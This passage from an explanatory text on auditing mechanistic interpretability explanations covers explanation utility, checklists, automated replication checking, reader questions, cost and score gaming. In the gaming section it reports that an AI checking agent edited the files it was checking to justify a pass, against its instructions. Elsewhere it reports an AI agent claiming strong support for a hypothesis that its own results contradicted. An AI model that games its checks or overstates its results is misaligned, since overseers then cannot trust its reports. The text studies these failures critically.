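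There is little evidence that disclosure works. Lin and Liu took the idea from economics, where disclosure has not ended disputes about causal claims, although they think it lets people argue about stated assumptions. Their survey suggests that publishing a method's failures may improve researchers' habits. By their stricter count, two of the seven papers on activation patching treated a score as support for a causal claim, compared with all six on sparse autoencoders and all three on methods such as DAS. They attribute the difference to published work on patching's pitfalls, but the numbers are small, and other differences between the groups could explain it.

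### Whether an explanation helps its readers

The safeguards so far test the explanation. Barez and colleagues also propose testing what it does for the people who read it, with a measure they call explanation utility:

explanation utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

Each P is the share of predictions about the model's behaviour that people get right. The inputs have to be new, because otherwise people could remember the results they had read about.

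Suppose a team claims that head 6.2 of a small language model makes the model close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. Eighty people who know how transformers work read a description of the task, and 40 of them also read the team's explanation, which has a diagram and a short narrative. Everyone then predicts the results of 20 experiments not covered in the explanation and says how sure they are of each prediction. Ten of the experiments use short sentences like those the team studied, and the other ten use long passages and quotations inside quotations.

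| Experiments (invented data) | Right without the explanation | Right with it | Explanation utility | Average confidence with it | Overconfidence gap with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short sentences | 62% | 90% | +28 points | 92% | 2 points |
| Long or nested | 58% | 54% | −4 points | 88% | 34 points |
| All 20 | 60% | 72% | +12 points | 90% | 18 points |

The people without the explanation were 62% confident on average and 60% accurate, so their overconfidence gap was only 2 points. The explanation improved accuracy by 12 points but raised confidence by 28, which widened the gap to 18 points.

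Readers' confidence was nearly justified on short sentences. On the other experiments, the explanation didn't help (the 4-point loss could easily be chance), but readers were almost as confident. They had applied a claim about short sentences to quotations in general. The team could fix this by stating the claim's limits next to the diagram, then testing whether the gap shrinks with new readers.

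A third group could read an equally neat but false explanation. If these readers were also about 90% confident but got only 60% of the predictions right, much of the confidence would come from having an explanation, whether or not it was true.

Utility depends on which experiments the team chooses and who the readers are. Barez and colleagues note that an explanation may be clear to interpretability researchers but unclear to experts in other fields, or the reverse. An explanation can also be useful without being true. The matrix-based explanation of group operations was wrong about the hidden layer, but it would have helped people predict the network's outputs almost perfectly. To test claims about a network's parts, researchers need to ask about interventions on those parts.

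### Audit checklists

An appendix to *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* has a checklist for claims that a small circuit explains a behaviour. A language model reads the written explanation and ticks an item only if it finds clear evidence for it. The ten items ask whether:

- the explanation claims to have found a small circuit, and the circuit is in fact small
- the circuit is both sufficient and necessary for the behaviour
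- the result holds on new data and doesn't rest on hand-picked examples
- the researchers intervened on the network and ran null controls
- they repeated the work with several random seeds or starting points
- they explored ties during pruning.

The paper demonstrates the tool on a toy explanation of a circuit for the Mary and John task. The explanation passed eight items and failed the last two, which covered seeds and ties.

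Many searches start with the whole network and repeatedly remove the component whose removal does the least harm. Ties matter because the search has to choose between equally good removals. If two heads do the same job, removing either one changes nothing, so the search removes one arbitrarily and the other becomes essential. The final circuit contains one head and looks minimal, but the opposite choice would have led to a different circuit that looked just as good. Exploring ties means running the search both ways and reporting both circuits.

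This demonstration shows how the checklist works but not whether its ticks are accurate. The tool checks only the text, so a false statement that the researchers had run a control would still get a tick. The list also has no item for completeness, the test that Wang and colleagues' circuit failed.

Bai and colleagues provide better evidence because they checked research by running its code. Their software, built on an AI coding agent, worked through a checklist for each of 30 projects, repeated the experiments, and tested whether the findings held for new data or models. Three human experts used the same checklist, with one expert reviewing each project.

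The software found 67 of the 87 failures that the experts found, and 51 that they had missed. It agreed with the experts on more than 80% of judgments in each category. When it could read only the final report, or could read the code but not run it, agreement fell to about 45% on average, partly because it marked too many items as failures. More than 90% of the projects had at least one problem with reproducibility, and 80% had at least one with consistency or evidence, though many of these problems were minor.

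In one project, an AI agent had to replicate the research on Mary and John. It wrote that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although its circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance, so it slightly favoured the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion from its training data. People who know the published explanation well could make the same mistake.

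These results probably make the software look somewhat better than it is. It ran three times on each project and counted a failure if any run reported one, while each expert looked only once, which partly explains the 51 extra failures. The experts who rated the quality of the software's judgments were also co-authors of the paper. Still, agreement dropped sharply when the code wasn't run, which suggests that a reader who has only the paper will miss a lot, however carefully they read.

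### Questions for readers

Most readers won't run any code, but they can still ask questions about an explanation. This list of questions starts with what the reader understands and then turns to the evidence. No one has tested the list as a whole on readers of circuit papers.

1. Can I write out the mechanism from memory? Put the paper away and describe how each part does its job. Places where you can say only what a part achieves are gaps, either in your understanding or in the paper.
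2. For each step of the story, what result would have shown that it was wrong, and did the researchers look for it? If every possible result would have fitted the step, the evidence for it is weak.
3. Did the researchers predict this result, or explain it afterwards?
4. What other explanation would fit the same results? A shortcut or a second route to the answer is a good place to start.
5. For each named component, did the researchers test its function in this network and on this task? Try replacing the name with "head 5.3" and see whether the sentence is still convincing.
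6. For each arrow in the diagram, what intervention supports it? If there is no arrow between two parts, find out whether the researchers tested the connection and found a small effect, or never tested it.
7. What does the diagram leave out, and did the test leave those parts working? The 87% score for Wang and colleagues' circuit, for example, relied on MLPs that the circuit doesn't include.
8. How many prompts did the researchers try, and on how many did the explanation work?
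9. Can I predict a result before reading it? Cover the next table, write down what you expect and how sure you are, and then look.

Writing out the mechanism comes first because looking at a diagram can hide gaps in your understanding. The gaps you find are a better guide than how discouraged you feel, since writing any explanation tends to lower people's ratings of their understanding. The last question is probably the most useful because it is the only one with a right or wrong answer. A reader who does this for a dozen papers will begin to learn how much to trust their own confidence.

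### Cost

Running all these checks on every explanation would take a lot of time and resources. In the study by Bai and colleagues, human experts spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project, and often more than 3.35 hours on projects by human researchers. The study's software usually took less than 30 minutes for projects by AI agents and about an hour for those by people. Barez and colleagues warn that fully evaluating a method may take too many resources for large studies, and that tests with human readers are slow. McCann could measure every component of the bracket network because it had only ten, but doing the same in a model with billions of parameters would be impractical.

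Some safeguards take more work than others. Writing down predictions, reporting how many prompts one tried, and listing assumptions take minutes or hours. Testing on new inputs and on random components takes somewhat longer, though most researchers already have the code. Studies with readers make sense mainly for explanations that many people will rely on, such as those a company submits to a regulator.

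Using an explanation to control a model successfully is not enough to show that the explanation is correct. In the editing experiments, edits worked in layers where causal tracing had found little. Success shows that the intervention works, but people still have to decide what counts as success and test for it under the conditions they care about.

### Gaming and false assurance

When a score decides whether an explanation passes, people have a reason to raise the score without improving the explanation. Mahale cites research showing that people can inflate two common scores, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, without changing the model's predictions or the explanations. In early runs, the checking software built by Bai and colleagues sometimes edited the files it was checking to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade this. Stricter prompts and restrictions on file access mostly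 fixed the problem.

A test is harder to game if the people who write the explanation don't know what it contains. Someone else can choose the prompts, or the experiments whose results readers have to predict, and keep them secret until the explanation is final. Using several kinds of tests also helps, because changes that raise one score may lower another. A test can still mislead if it measures only the probability of one answer. Suppose a model that sorts descriptions of patients gives "urgent" and "not urgent" a probability of 30% each, with the rest spread over other words. A patch that raises both to 45% makes "urgent" 1.5 times as likely, but the model still doesn't prefer it to "not urgent". *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* describes an imagined audit of a heart-attack detector that finds this kind of error. The audited study looks sound on corruption, baselines and reproduction,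 but fails because it measured only the probability of "urgent".

Checklists can also create the false confidence they are supposed to prevent. A row of ticks can look like proof, and people can write a section on assumptions without thinking about them. Lin and Liu accept this and want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from boilerplate. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* calls for guidelines that are one consideration among many and can be revised over time. Bai and colleagues also found that yes-or-no items suit mixed evidence poorly. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure because it shows only that the explanation avoided the problems on the list, while a failure identifies something specific to fix. Reporting the actual result instead of a tick, such as "0.73 times the effect of random components", would make weak results harder to hide.

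### Stories and pictures as sources of hypotheses

Checking explanations need not drive out the stories and pictures that give researchers ideas. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition essential and say that, other things being equal, an intuitive method is better than an unintuitive one. They object to intuition that nobody has checked. A reader of the three-step story about Mary and John, for example, can work out that an extra sentence about Mary would cause the model to make mistakes, which can't be inferred from a list of 26 heads.

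A paper can explain a circuit as a story and still show which parts have support if the researchers note beside each step whether they predicted it, tested it on new inputs, or only found it plausible. For GPT-2 small, the notes would mark the copying by the Name Movers as tested and the hedging by the Negative Name Movers as a guess.
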